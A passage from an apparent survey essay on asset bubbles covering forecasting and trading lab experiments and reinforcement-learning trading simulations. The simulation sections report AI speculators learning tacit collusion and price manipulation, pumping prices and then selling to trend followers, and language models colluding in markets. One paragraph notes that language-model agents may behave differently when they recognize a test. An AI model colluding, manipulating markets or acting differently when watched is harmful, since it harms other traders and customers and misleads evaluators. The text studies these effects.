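The theorems also assume the game is fixed, but its rules can be changed. For example, the bar could sell only 60 tickets, or a city could charge a toll on the busier road.

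Agents that try to outguess one another may become harder to predict. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) considers two people playing rock-paper-scissors. If one plays rock too often, the other plays more paper, which gives the first a reason to play more scissors. As they keep adapting to each other, both may gradually lose their habits and play the three moves almost equally often.

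## Laboratory experiments: how people forecast prices that depend on their forecasts

Stock prices reveal so little about how people switch between forecasting rules that economists have also studied forecasting in the laboratory. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants only predict the price, and a computer turns their predictions into trades. A strange price can therefore come only from the forecasts, whereas in an ordinary experimental market it could also come from bad trades based on good forecasts.

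### Six forecasters and a computer that trades

*Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments* (Anufriev and Hommes, 2012) describes the usual procedure for the asset market with a fundamental value of 60. Six people each advise a large pension fund for 50 periods. They know the dividend and the interest rate, so they could calculate the fundamental value. They also know that higher forecasts increase demand for the asset, but they don't know the price equation, how many others are forecasting, or what the others predict. In each period they see all past prices and their own past forecasts, then predict the next period's price. The current price depends on these predictions, so they must forecast two periods beyond the last price they have seen.

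A perfect forecast earns 50 cents, a forecast off by 3.5 earns about 37 cents, and one off by 7 or more earns nothing. Anyone who predicts 60 therefore earns nothing while the price is above 67, even though 60 is the correct valuation.

In *Coordination of Expectations in Asset Pricing Experiments*, Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2005) ran 14 of these markets and allowed forecasts between 0 and 100. Ten included a robot trader that always predicted the fundamental value. The robot's share of the market grew as the price moved away from that value, from zero at the fundamental value to about 10% when the price was 20 away and 18% when it was 40 away.

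Seven of the markets with robots had identical settings, including the same random shocks, but their prices behaved differently. The price moved slowly toward 60 in two markets, oscillated throughout in two, and oscillated less and less in two. A typing error probably disturbed the seventh. The price converged in one of the four markets without a robot and swung widely in the other three.

In *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008), the same team removed the robot and the random shocks and raised the highest permitted forecast to 1,000. Bubbles formed in five of the six groups. In *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* (2012), Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes studied the three clearest bubbles, which began in period 7 and lasted until period 26 or 29. A rational bubble would have multiplied the price's distance from 60 by only 2.5 in 19 periods. These bubbles grew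 faster than that, and their growth rate rose toward the end. The level of the price predicted the next growth rate better than the previous growth rate did, which suggests that high prices themselves encouraged higher forecasts. However, the estimates rest on only about 20 periods per group.

A bubble cannot grow past the cap on forecasts. If everyone predicts the maximum of 1,000, the price is 955, so everyone misses by 45 and earns nothing. Hüsler and colleagues were surprised that forecasts didn't level off well below the cap, because they assumed that participants knew about it. According to Saxena and colleagues, participants learned of the cap only if they tried to exceed it.

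The limit of 100 in the earlier experiment kept prices below about 98, apart from small shocks, so the participants' good sense can't fully explain its milder results.

### Two markets that differ only in sign

Earlier comparisons of positive and negative feedback were flawed because participants forecast two periods ahead in one kind of market and one period ahead in the other. Heemeijer and colleagues had everyone forecast one period ahead, in either the asset market or its mirror image, so that only the sign of the feedback differed. They added a little random noise (standard deviation 0.5) to both prices. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004) gives a detailed early account of the experiment, which had 78 participants, mostly students, in 13 groups of six.

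| | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 6 | 7 |
| Effect on the price of raising the average forecast by 1 | −0.952 | +0.952 |
| Period by which four of the six people in each group had forecast within 5% of the price | 8 | 4 |
| Price | Swung at first, then settled near 60, usually well before period 10 | Mostly oscillated slowly around 60 |

Participants in the positive-feedback groups agreed on a price sooner than those in the negative-feedback groups, even without seeing one another's forecasts, but that price was usually wrong. Heemeijer and colleagues report that, from the third period on, the negative-feedback prices were significantly closer to 60 in 44 of 48 periods.

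The first few periods help explain the difference. In a typical negative-feedback market, many people initially expected the first price to repeat. Instead, the price jumped to the other side of 60, most of them earned nothing, and by the third period they had largely abandoned that forecast. In a typical positive-feedback market, the same forecast could earn nearly the maximum, so people had no reason to change it. Later they did well by predicting that the latest price movement would continue.

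Participants in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum overall. Four of the seven positive-feedback groups earned more than the negative-feedback groups, after allowing for personal characteristics. Participants therefore could not have told from their earnings alone that anything was wrong with the price.

The forecasts of 40 participants fitted a simple formula that combined the last price, the person's own last forecast, the value 60 and the latest price change. The 19 in negative-feedback markets typically forecast somewhere between the last price and 60, and paid little attention to trends. The other 21 tended to extend the trend and ignore 60.

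We can judge whether these people dampened or amplified price movements by comparing them with six forecasters who always expect the last price to repeat. With such forecasters, a price 10 away from 60 would still be about 6 away after ten periods in either market, and only noise would start new swings. People under negative feedback settled the price much faster than this, so they dampened the movements. People under positive feedback repeatedly overshot 60, so they amplified them.

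Results from similar people therefore support both positions. Adaptive agents correct a shared mistake when it loses them money, as the first position expects, but they can prolong it when it earns them money. The amplification was modest in this experiment, which again limited forecasts to between 0 and 100. Most of the oscillations seemed to be shrinking, and Heemeijer and colleagues thought general convergence was possible if the markets ran longer.

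### Four rules and the switching between them

Anufriev and Hommes tried to explain why identical markets behaved so differently. A simple formula described the forecasts of 63 of the 84 people in the 2005 experiment, and they used such estimates to build a model with four forecasting rules. In the table, the last price is 70, the one before it was 66, the forecaster's last forecast was 68, and the average of all past prices is 60.

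| Rule | Forecast | Price if everyone uses the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive: move 65% of the way from the last forecast to the last price | 69.3 | Returns smoothly to 60 |
| Weak trend following: last price plus 0.4 times its last change | 71.6 | Returns smoothly to 60 |
| Strong trend following: last price plus 1.3 times its last change | 75.2 | Swings more and more widely |
| Anchoring and adjustment: halfway between the last price and the average past price, plus the last change | 69.0 | Returns to 60 slowly, with swings |

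Each rule's score depends on its squared forecasting errors, with recent errors counting most. In every period, some people keep their current rule and the rest choose a rule using the logit formula from Brock and Hommes's models. The model has three free parameters: how long people remember errors, how many keep their rule, and the intensity of choice.

Small early differences can then decide the outcome. If many people begin with the adaptive rule, prices move smoothly, the adaptive rule forecasts well, and more people adopt it. If most begin by following the trend, the trend continues and trend-following forecasts well.

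Some participants did switch in this way. One predicted 60 for the first four periods, but the others predicted less and the price came out much lower, so this person began to follow the trend. Until period 24, another predicted that the last price would repeat, and then started extrapolating. A third did not learn quickly from failure and followed the trend strongly almost to the end, despite large errors whenever the price changed direction.

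Anufriev and Hommes fitted the model to all 20 markets from the 2005 and 2008 experiments. It predicted prices better than rational expectations, several models in which everyone uses the same rule, and a standard statistical forecast based on the last two prices. It also did better on periods left out of the fitting. This is good evidence that people use different rules, but weaker evidence for the exact switching mechanism. Anufriev and Hommes chose the rules after studying these participants, and predicting one period ahead is fairly easy when prices move smoothly.

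In *Evolutionary Selection of Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Markets*, Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse tested a version of the model on Heemeijer's markets. The adaptive rule came to dominate under negative feedback, and trend following came to dominate under positive feedback.

In a rival explanation, people never switch rules. Pei (2024), in *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?*, analyzed 41,490 forecasts by 801 people in 18 learning-to-forecast experiments. Participants seemed to keep adjusting their forecasts toward the latest price, and to change how strongly they adjusted only when an error was larger than they would tolerate. If so, shared mistakes are especially hard to correct under positive feedback, because they produce only small forecast errors and so give people little reason to adjust more strongly.

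Pei found no such tolerance among professional forecasters in a survey about the economy. Students who must make 50 forecasts within two hours may have less time and attention to spare. The comparison is loose, though, because nobody paid the professionals for accuracy and they predicted different things from the students.

### What steadies these markets

Traders who always predict fundamental value can stop price swings from growing if they make up enough of the market. With the trend rule from the earlier six-forecaster example, an eighth is enough. The robot in the 2005 experiment reached that share when the price was about 27 away from 60. It could therefore limit large swings but do little about small ones. This fits the results, in which the markets with a robot and a fundamental value of 60 had smaller swings but often kept oscillating.

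Weaker feedback from forecasts to prices should also help stabilize the market. The strongest trend followers in the 2005 experiment expected the price to change by about 1.3 times its last change. Even if everyone in the market forecast this way, prices would settle if raising the average forecast by 1 raised the price by less than 0.77, instead of the experiment's 0.952.

Evans, Hommes and colleagues, in *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, weakened the feedback by asking people to forecast further ahead. This could work because more distant prices are discounted more heavily. In the simple asset equation, if today's price depended on the price people expect in ten periods, raising that forecast by 1 would raise today's price by only 0.61. In their experiment, markets with short horizons strayed from fundamental value for long periods, while those with even a modest share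 of long-horizon forecasters converged.

Large bubbles still formed in six of seven markets when experimenters later put 21 to 32 people in each. Averaging more forecasts reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not a shared tendency to follow the trend. A larger group does limit the effect of one person's typing error. If someone types 600 instead of 60, the price rises by 86 in a group of six and by 17 in a group of 30.

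Better information about fundamental value also does not eliminate bubbles. When experimenters compared three levels of such information, sizable bubbles appeared at every level, even when the same people played repeatedly.

### What happens when nobody trades

The design removes much of what Friedman's argument relies on. Participants are paid only for the accuracy of each forecast, so someone who foresees a crash five periods ahead can't bet on it. Bad forecasters also can't go bankrupt, so each person has the same influence on the price in period 50 as in period 1, however badly they have done.

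The design also removes some ways participants could make a bubble worse. They can't buy early to attract trend followers, or hold the asset while a bubble grows, as speculators do in the models of De Long and of Abreu and Brunnermeier. The computer acts only on their forecast of the next price, so planning further ahead has little value.

Some evidence suggests that the lack of trading did not create the instability. In a later experiment with positive feedback, some groups only forecast prices, others only chose how much to buy or sell, and others did both. Prices strayed from fundamental value in all three kinds of group, and they strayed further when people traded. In some bubbles, prices reached three times fundamental value.

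The strength of the feedback is harder to know outside the laboratory. The experimenters set it at 0.952 by choosing an interest rate of 5% per period and making the price depend only on the participants' forecasts, noise and the robot. In a real market, investors with long horizons or producers who can increase supply may weaken the feedback, while borrowed money and forced sales may strengthen it.

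## Laboratory experiments: whether experience ends bubbles among human traders

In another kind of laboratory market, people trade shares with one another for real money instead of only forecasting prices. Experimenters can run the same market several times with the same people, which makes it the closest human test of the claim that agents who have seen a runaway price will stop the next one.

### An asset that loses value on schedule

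Most of this research builds on the experimental design in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988), which researchers have since also tried on language models. Participants receive cash and shares and typically trade for 15 rounds. After each round, all shares pay the same random dividend, and everyone knows the possible dividends and their probabilities. In one version, the dividend is 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability, or 24 cents on average. The shares are worthless after the last dividend and cash earns no interest, so a share's fundamental value is 24 cents times the number of dividends left.

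| Round | Dividends left | Fundamental value | Most the dividends could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | $3.60 | $9.00 |
| 5 | 11 | $2.64 | $6.60 |
| 10 | 6 | $1.44 | $3.60 |
| 15 | 1 | $0.24 | $0.60 |

A trader who pays $4 in round 10 can only get the money back by reselling. Yet among first-time traders, prices typically start below fundamental value, rise well above it even as it falls, and crash near the end. Williams and colleagues saw a bubble and a crash in 14 of their 22 experiments.

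When the same people trade in a second run, the bubble is usually smaller and peaks earlier. By the third run it has usually disappeared, according to the journalist Virginia Postrel's article *Pop Psychology*. In *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, Porter and Smith reviewed the first seven years of these experiments and concluded that only experience shared by the whole group had led traders to trade at fundamental value.

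The finding that experience reduces bubbles has held up better than most in the field. Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, repeated four well-known studies with 1,544 participants in 166 markets. It was one of only three results that replicated, out of 14 that the original studies had reported as significant.

Participants start each run with fresh cash and shares, however badly they did before. The improvement from run to run must therefore come from learning, not from the process Friedman had in mind, in which traders who lose money drop out. Something like that process does occur within a single run. Postrel reports that bubbles start to burst when traders who buy because the price is rising run out of money.

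### Learning when to sell

In *Traders' Expectations in Asset Markets*, Haruvy, Lahav and Noussair (2007) tested whether traders learn what the shares are worth, and that the other traders know it too, by asking them to predict future prices as they went through the same 15-round market four times.

The predictions mostly extended trends from the current run and earlier ones. First-time traders rarely expected a downturn. Experienced traders expected one, but usually thought it would come later than it did.

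This suggests another way for bubbles to disappear. Suppose the price peaked in round 11 of the first run. Traders who expect the same again plan to sell in round 10, and their sales bring the peak forward to round 9. In the next run they plan to sell in round 8, and the peak comes earlier still. After a few runs, there is no time left for a bubble, even if nobody has thought about fundamental value. A similar race to sell first stops partway in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, where traders don't know how much the others know, whereas in the laboratory everyone has watched the same crash.

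Traders who can predict the crowd also have a financial reason to keep doing so. Carlé, Lahav and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneity of Beliefs and Trade in Experimental Asset Markets*, found that traders with more accurate price expectations earned more. During a bubble, being accurate means expecting prices to depart from fundamental value.

Deck, Porter and Smith (2012), in *Double Bubbles in Assets Markets with Multiple Generations*, found that experienced traders' price expectations did take fundamental value into account. Traders may well learn both to consider fundamental value and to anticipate a crash from when the last bubble burst, but the timing of the last bubble helps them only if the next one is similar.

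### Whether the first bubbles were just confusion

Shares that lose value every round are unusual, and participants may have misunderstood them. If so, the experiments would show that people eventually understand the instructions, and would be weak evidence about bubbles elsewhere.

In 2012, Michael Kirchler, Jürgen Huber and Thomas Stöckl tested whether confusion about fundamental value causes bubbles. They found large pricing errors when fundamental value fell over time, and a questionnaire showed that many participants had expected it to stay constant. When the experimenters described the asset as shares in a gold mine that would run out, rather than simply as shares, prices came much closer to fundamental value. The dividends were the same under both descriptions, so confusion must have caused a good part of the original bubbles.

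Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott had reached a related conclusion in 2001. They made speculation impossible by preventing buyers from reselling, and bubbles still appeared. These buyers couldn't have overpaid in the hope of reselling at a higher price, so some of the overpricing must have come from mistakes. The researchers also found that people traded partly because the experiment gave them nothing else to do.

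These results weaken the case for treating the 1988 bubbles as models of bubbles in real markets, where speculation presumably matters more. But confusion about a falling value can't explain all laboratory bubbles, because they also form when the value is constant and the experimenters announce it in advance.

### Bubbles that survive three runs

In *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* (Kopányi-Peuker and Weber, 2018), the asset paid a dividend of 0 or 10 points each period, and cash earned 4% interest. The asset's fundamental value was therefore always 5 / 0.04 = 125, which the experimenters also paid for each share at the end. Groups of six traded in the same market three times. They knew each run would last between 25 and 40 periods, but not exactly how long.

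Some groups traded with each other by submitting bids and offers in every period, and a computer found the price at which supply met demand. Other groups only forecast the price, as in the learning-to-forecast experiments. The table covers the groups that knew from the start that the final payment would be 125. A run counts as a bubble if its average price was at least 250, twice the final payment.

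| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price when people traded | 583 | 540 | 500 |
| Bubbles in nine trading groups | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Average price when people only forecast | 475 | 481 | 474 |
| Bubbles in nine forecasting groups | 8 | 9 | 9 |

The traders improved slowly at best. If the average price kept falling at the same rate, it would take about ten identical runs to drop below the bubble threshold. The forecasters, who earned money only for accuracy, didn't improve at all.

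In both kinds of group, bubbles did come earlier with experience. The forecasting groups' prices in the first half of a run were on average 30% lower than over the whole run in the first run, but 38% higher in the third. So the participants had learned something about timing, but their bubbles didn't unravel as in the 15-round market.

Kopányi-Peuker and Weber initially suspected that the long and uncertain duration was the reason. They tested this with 60 new trading groups in *The role of the end time in experimental asset markets* (2024). Some markets lasted about 15 periods and others about 30, and only some participants knew exactly when theirs would end. Neither difference had a significant effect. Bubbles appeared in 53 of the 60 groups in the first run, 50 in the second and 46 in the third.

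The amount of cash mattered much more. Each participant began with 5,500 points of cash and three shares worth 125 points each, so the market held enough cash to buy every share at 1,833 points. With only 375 points of cash each, participants could have paid at most 125 points per share to buy them all. When Kopányi-Peuker and Weber made cash scarce relative to the value of the shares, prices stayed close to fundamental value.

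Scarce cash limits how far overconfident buyers can push the price and how long they can keep it there. It is hard to say whether scarce or plentiful cash is more realistic. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber argue that plentiful cash is, because investors' total wealth is large compared with the value of any single asset. But investors outside the laboratory have many other things to buy.

### Professional traders

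Three runs in an afternoon are not much experience compared with a career. The 1988 study included one market of businesspeople from the Tucson area, where the price strayed further from fundamental value than in most of the student markets, but a single market is weak evidence. *Bubbles and Financial Professionals* (Weitzel, Huber and colleagues, 2020) reports on 116 markets with 412 professionals and 502 students. The professionals worked in jobs such as trading and fund management and averaged about ten years' experience.

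Most markets had eight traders and lasted 20 periods. All traders knew that the experimenters would buy back each share at the end for 28, its constant fundamental value. The table shows how far the average price was above that value in the median market.

| Market conditions | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Cash stays equal to the value of the shares | 10% | 3% |
| Cash grows to ten times their value, with short selling | 14% | 7% |
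| Cash grows to ten times their value, without short selling | 48% | 13% |
| Cash is always ten times their value | 309% | 58% |

Short selling means selling shares one doesn't own and paying for them later, which lets a trader profit from a falling price. Professionals did significantly better than students only in the last two rows, where conditions favored bubbles. When cash was ten times the shares' value throughout, four of ten professional markets still had a bubble, compared with eight of 12 student markets. Weitzel and colleagues counted a bubble only when a market had an unusually high peak, a steep rise and a severe crash, so these counts are not comparable with Kopányi-Peuker and Weber's.

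The trading rules could matter as much as the traders. When cash was growing, allowing students to sell short reduced their overpricing from 48% to 14%, about the same level as when professionals traded instead.

Professionals also steadied markets they shared with students. In markets with four professionals, four students and plenty of cash, median overpricing was 60%, almost the same as in markets with only professionals. This is good evidence that experienced people can dampen a bubble even when they are only half the traders.

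It is less clear why professionals are better at this. They scored about the same as students on tests of reasoning, reflection, planning backward from a goal and reading other people's emotions. Weitzel and colleagues suggest that real-world market experience gives professionals a more intuitive understanding of prices. But overpricing wasn't significantly related to traders' years in the industry, although 30 markets are too few to rule out an effect. People who choose and keep jobs in finance may also differ from students in ways these tests don't measure.

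### Changed markets and newcomers

Experience helps most when the same people return to the same market. In *Thar She Blows*, Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008) waited until traders had learned to price the shares correctly, then gave them much more cash and made the dividends more uncertain. A bubble formed again. In other groups, which faced these harder conditions from the first run, bubbles mostly disappeared with experience, but a few still formed in the third run. Hussam and colleagues concluded that experience ends bubbles only if conditions stay the same and within a certain range.

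A trader who has learned only when to sell would be poorly prepared for such a change, since more cash can keep a bubble going for longer. One who has learned to calculate fundamental value could recalculate it, but might still buy in the hope of reselling. An AI agent trained repeatedly in one simulated market could have the same problem. Good results in that market wouldn't show which lesson the agent had learned, so its developers would have to test it with different amounts of cash and dividends.

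Bubbles can stay weak when newcomers join experienced traders, at least if the newcomers only replace people who leave. In *Bubbles and Experience* (Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore, 2005), groups of six traded together for three runs. For the fourth run, the experimenters replaced two or four of the six with people who had never traded in such a market. Even when only two experienced traders remained, bubbles were much weaker than among beginners.

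The outcome is different when newcomers bring additional money. Deck and colleagues studied a market in which each share lasted 25 periods but no trader stayed for more than 15. Prices rose when a new generation arrived with cash and fell when an old one left with its cash, so a single asset went through two bubbles. In 2015, Kirchler and colleagues likewise found that a steady arrival of new traders with cash reliably produced bubbles. Once experienced traders have sold all their shares, those who can't sell short can't stop newcomers from bidding up the price.

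AI agents could avoid part of this problem, because a developer can copy an experienced agent's memory into a new agent. Newcomers would then start with experience, although they would still bring new money.

Outside the laboratory, conditions often change at the same time as new money enters the market. Markus Brunnermeier and Isabel Schnabel examined 23 bubbles from the past 400 years and found that loose monetary policy, lending booms and capital inflows often preceded or accompanied them.

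## Simulations: what reinforcement-learning traders and sellers learn to do

Simulated traders can learn from billions of runs, while people in laboratory markets get only a few. Researchers can also put several learning programs into one market and watch how they change one another's behavior. Much of this work uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that can cycle forever when several agents use it in the same game.

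### How a Q-learning agent learns

A Q-learning agent's payoff estimates form a table, with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each entry covers profits both now and later. After every action, the agent updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the weight given to the newest experience, and ρ is how much a profit next period counts compared with the same profit now. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) sets α at 0.01 and ρ at 0.95. With that ρ, a steady profit of 1 per period is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20.

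Suppose an agent's estimate for a large order is 20. It places the order and earns 3, and the highest estimate in the next situation is also 20. The new estimate is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × (3 + 0.95 × 20) = 20.02. One good result barely changes the estimate for that order, and every other estimate stays the same.

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random to learn about the alternatives. Random choices gradually become rarer. With Dou and colleagues' settings, half of all choices are still random after about 14 million periods. Dou and colleagues initially fill the table with the profit each action would bring if the other agents acted at random, but they found that other starting values made little difference.

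### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

In the best-known study of this kind, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning sellers repeatedly set prices for competing products. The sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices. Nobody had instructed them to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate.

These prices are stable, but customers pay too much, as drivers did at the German petrol stations.

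Learning sellers don't always settle on a steady price. Timo Klein (2021) simulated two Q-learning sellers of an identical product that took turns setting prices. The sellers earned more than they would have under competition, but when they had many prices to choose from, their prices often cycled. They undercut each other in small steps until one raised its price sharply, and then the undercutting began again.

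### Speculators that learn to hold back

Dou and colleagues moved the question to a financial market. Each period brings a new asset that expires when the period ends, like an option on its last day. Four groups trade it:

- Two AI speculators know exactly what the asset will pay.
- Noise traders buy or sell at random.
- Other investors buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above, whatever the asset is worth today.
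- A market maker sets the price after seeing the orders. It tries to avoid a large position of its own and to keep the price close to the asset's value.

The speculators' tables cover today's value and the previous period's value and price. That makes 3,100 situations, each with 15 possible order sizes.

An example with rounder numbers shows why the speculators might hold back. An asset usually worth 100 is worth 112 today, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1.

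| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 108 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 106 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 107 | 20 | 15 |

Competing speculators buy 4 each. Both would earn more if they bought 3 each, but then either could earn still more by going back to 4.

When there was little noise trading, the two simulated speculators learned to trade less aggressively. They earned about 10% more than competing speculators would, roughly three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make. This restraint lasted because, if the price moved too far given the asset's value, both traded aggressively in the next period, which reduced both their profits.

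Dou and colleagues tested this by adding unexpected noise trades after the speculators had finished learning. A trade equal to 0.25% of a speculator's average order did not change what the speculators did next. Trades of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% set off similar bursts of aggressive trading, which were much weaker a period later. In the period after the 2.5% trade, the price was further from normal than the trade had pushed it, so the punishment briefly amplified a small disturbance. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the speculators' tables, the extra profit disappeared.

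The speculators arrived at this arrangement without reasoning about each other. While both still traded mostly at random, large orders earned more on average, so both came to prefer them. As the random choices became rarer, both placed large orders all the time, and their profits fell. Each speculator's estimate of what a large order would earn after a normal price then kept dropping, because such orders led to both trading aggressively, which was unprofitable. Eventually the estimate fell below the one for a small order, and both switched to small orders after a normal price.

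Heavy noise trading makes the price useless for detecting a rival's large order. The speculators still held back, but this time because they rarely retried large orders after an unlucky loss. Suppose an agent values a large order at 20 and a small one at 19.5. It places the large order, noise traders happen to push the price the same way, and the agent loses 100. If the best estimate in the next situation is 20, which is discounted to 19, the large order's estimate drops to 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × (−100 + 19) = 18.99. The small order now looks better, so the agent rarely tries the large one again and has little chance to correct the estimate. A lucky gain of 100 would have raised the estimate to 20.99, but the agent would then have kept placing large orders, and later results would have brought the estimate back down.

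Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. Large orders are affected most because their results vary most. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price triggers. When they forced one speculator to trade more aggressively in the noisy market, the other did not react. When there were few of the investors who ignore today's value, over-pruning was also the cause at both noise levels tested. The market maker then concentrates on working out the asset's value from the orders, so speculators must trade cautiously to hide what they know. The price again consists mostly of noise.

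Both routes make prices less informative. In the table above, the price reflects 8 of the 12 points of news when speculators compete, but only 6 when they hold back. Because the price responds less to news, a market like this could look calmer even as its prices became a worse guide to value. Dou and colleagues also found lower liquidity, meaning that the market absorbs random orders less easily.

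*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects that collusion requires an agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues instead define it by behavior. Their speculators earn more than they would by competing, and each passes up a short-term gain that would hurt the others. Brown's objection matters for the law, but it doesn't change the effect on prices.

A better algorithm could reduce over-pruning. A lower α averages over more results, so one bad loss has less effect. But when Dou and colleagues let the agents learn which α to use, the agents sometimes settled on less advanced versions of the algorithm, even though either agent could have earned more by upgrading alone. If one upgraded, the other would have a reason to follow, and both would then earn less. Competition may therefore fail to push traders toward the algorithms that make prices most accurate.

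### Planning agents that build a bubble together

In that market every asset expires after one period, so nobody can push up its price and sell it later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) studies a market where this is possible, with trend followers, arbitrageurs with limited means, and a few large speculators who know the asset's value.

Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls the basic algorithm "reactive" because it only responds to past outcomes. This makes it harder for a trader to create a bubble, because the trader must first pay more than the asset is worth and earns nothing until the followers have bought. A later profit affects the estimate for the first purchase only through the "best estimate in the next situation", so its effect moves back one step at a time over many repetitions. Dou and colleagues therefore gave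 their speculators a planning module, which predicts how today's trade will change the situations that follow.

The planning speculators learned to manipulate the price. When the asset's value rose, they bought together and pushed the price well above the new value. Then they sold to the trend followers, and the price fell back to that value. Goldstein (2026) describes this reversal as crash-like in slides on the same research. The speculators could also drive a price too low before buying back. Reactive Q-learners behaved differently, so here the ability to plan made prices less stable.

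The speculators did this when trend following was strong. A simple example suggests why. Suppose two speculators together buy 10 units of an asset worth 100, each unit moves the price by 1, and everyone who trades in the same period gets the same price. The speculators pay 110 per unit. If nobody else bought, selling would take the price back to 100. If followers buy half a unit for every point the price has risen, they add 5 to the price, and the speculators sell at 105, at a loss. If followers buy one and a half units per point, the speculators sell at 115, at a profit. Arbitrageurs with plenty of capital would make this harder by selling as soon as the price rose above 100.

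Even with enough followers, the speculators must trust one another, and Dou identifies two obstacles. One is time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that suits everybody at the start no longer does once the bubble is large. Suppose two speculators plan to sell everything together next period, the trend will add 5 points to the price by then, and each unit sold lowers the price by 1 point. If each holds 2 units, selling together next period gets them 1 point more than today's price, while selling alone today gets 2 points less, so both prefer to wait. If each holds 10 units, selling together next period gets them 15 points less than today's price, while selling alone today gets only 10 less, so both want to sell first.

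The other obstacle is weak punishment. Speculators who trade the same assets repeatedly can threaten to compete fiercely with anyone who cheats. But these threats are weak when no large bubble forms, presumably because there is then little profit to take away, so they do little to deter a speculator from staying out of the buying.

Dou and colleagues first show in theory that speculators can overcome both obstacles in equilibrium. In the simulations, the agents found a way to do this without communicating, using what the paper calls compounded price-trigger rules. A single price trigger, as in the earlier market, compares one price with what it should have been. Because a bubble lasts several periods, the compounded rules probably combine a series of these checks. A price that is too low while the bubble is growing could mean that an agent has not bought or has sold early.

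The speculators' profit comes from the trend followers, as in the 1990 model of rational speculators who feed a trend. In that model each speculator took the price as given, whereas the speculators here are few and large enough to move it, and they have to coordinate. They also differ from the riders in Aldridge's cryptocurrency market, who join a trend that the herd has already begun.

This is the clearest simulation evidence that a more capable agent can amplify instability. It also suggests that this won't happen when trend following is weak, because a bubble then isn't profitable. More speculators should also make coordination harder. If ten speculators held 2 units each, a joint sale would lower the price by 20 instead of 4, so everyone would again want to sell first.

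Agents can coordinate on something harmful without a planning module. Yang's *AI Coordination and Self-Fulfilling Financial Crises* simulates Q-learning traders who decide whether to join a speculative attack, and finds that they can coordinate well enough to trigger a crisis.

### How much carries over to real markets

Goldstein argues that these results are quite credible for real markets. A common worry about laboratory experiments is that people behave differently when they know they are in one, but Goldstein says AI agents don't distinguish an experiment from a real market.

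This is convincing for Q-learning, because the agent's table of prices and order sizes doesn't record whether it is in a laboratory and would produce the same trades anywhere. It is less convincing for agents built on language models, which can sometimes recognize a test and may behave differently in one. Such a model might avoid manipulation because it appears to be in a test, so a simulation in which it doesn't manipulate the market would be weaker evidence than one in which it does.

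Even for Q-learning, the argument doesn't account for differences between the two markets, though the agent may be the same in both. Dou and colleagues describe their work on collusion as a qualitative proof of concept.

One difference from real markets is the time available for learning. Dou and colleagues' agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods for their strategies to stabilize. On an American stock exchange, that would be between three and about 8,500 years of trading if a period lasted one second, or between one day and eight and a half years if it lasted a millisecond. A firm could train its agent in a simulator instead, but the agent would then learn to cooperate with the simulator's traders. Dou and colleagues' speculators also learned together, using identical algorithms and settings. Agents from rival firms might not respond to each other's punishments in the same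 way, although they would be more similar if the firms built on the same underlying model.

Most of the other traders in these simulations also follow fixed rules. The market maker in the collusion study does adapt, by re-estimating its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods. The results also held when it used Q-learning. But the investors who ignore today's value never learn that they are losing money to the speculators. As in De Long's model, the speculators in the planning study would gain less if the trend followers learned from their losses.

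But followers might themselves be learning agents. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning traders in a simulated stock market and found that those with no experience of bubbles traded like short-term trend followers. Many such beginners in a market could give planning speculators the strong feedback they need.

The algorithms are simple, but more sophisticated ones can also collude. When Dou and colleagues gave their speculators longer histories of prices and orders, collusion through price triggers became stronger. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) used deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, in a market calibrated to be more realistic. Their traders behaved broadly as a fully informed rational investor would, though they sometimes fell short. In *Strategic AI in Cournot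 Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) found that language models choosing how much to produce also colluded without an agreement, raising prices to as much as 200% above the competitive equilibrium. Better algorithms may remove the collusion that comes from over-pruning, but these results give little reason to think they would remove collusion sustained by punishment.

Human traders could still limit what such agents do. Goldstein expects humans to remain in the market because they have sources of information that algorithms lack. Early theoretical work by the same team suggests that humans will often keep an advantage.

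## Experiments with language models as forecasters and traders

Q-learning agents start with no information about markets and may need billions of periods to learn a strategy. A large language model can trade from the first period because its training text covers dividends, bubbles and crashes. Researchers have put such models into laboratory markets that economists designed for people. In each period, a program sends the model a text description of the market, and the model returns a forecast or an order.

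### Prices that stayed near fundamental value

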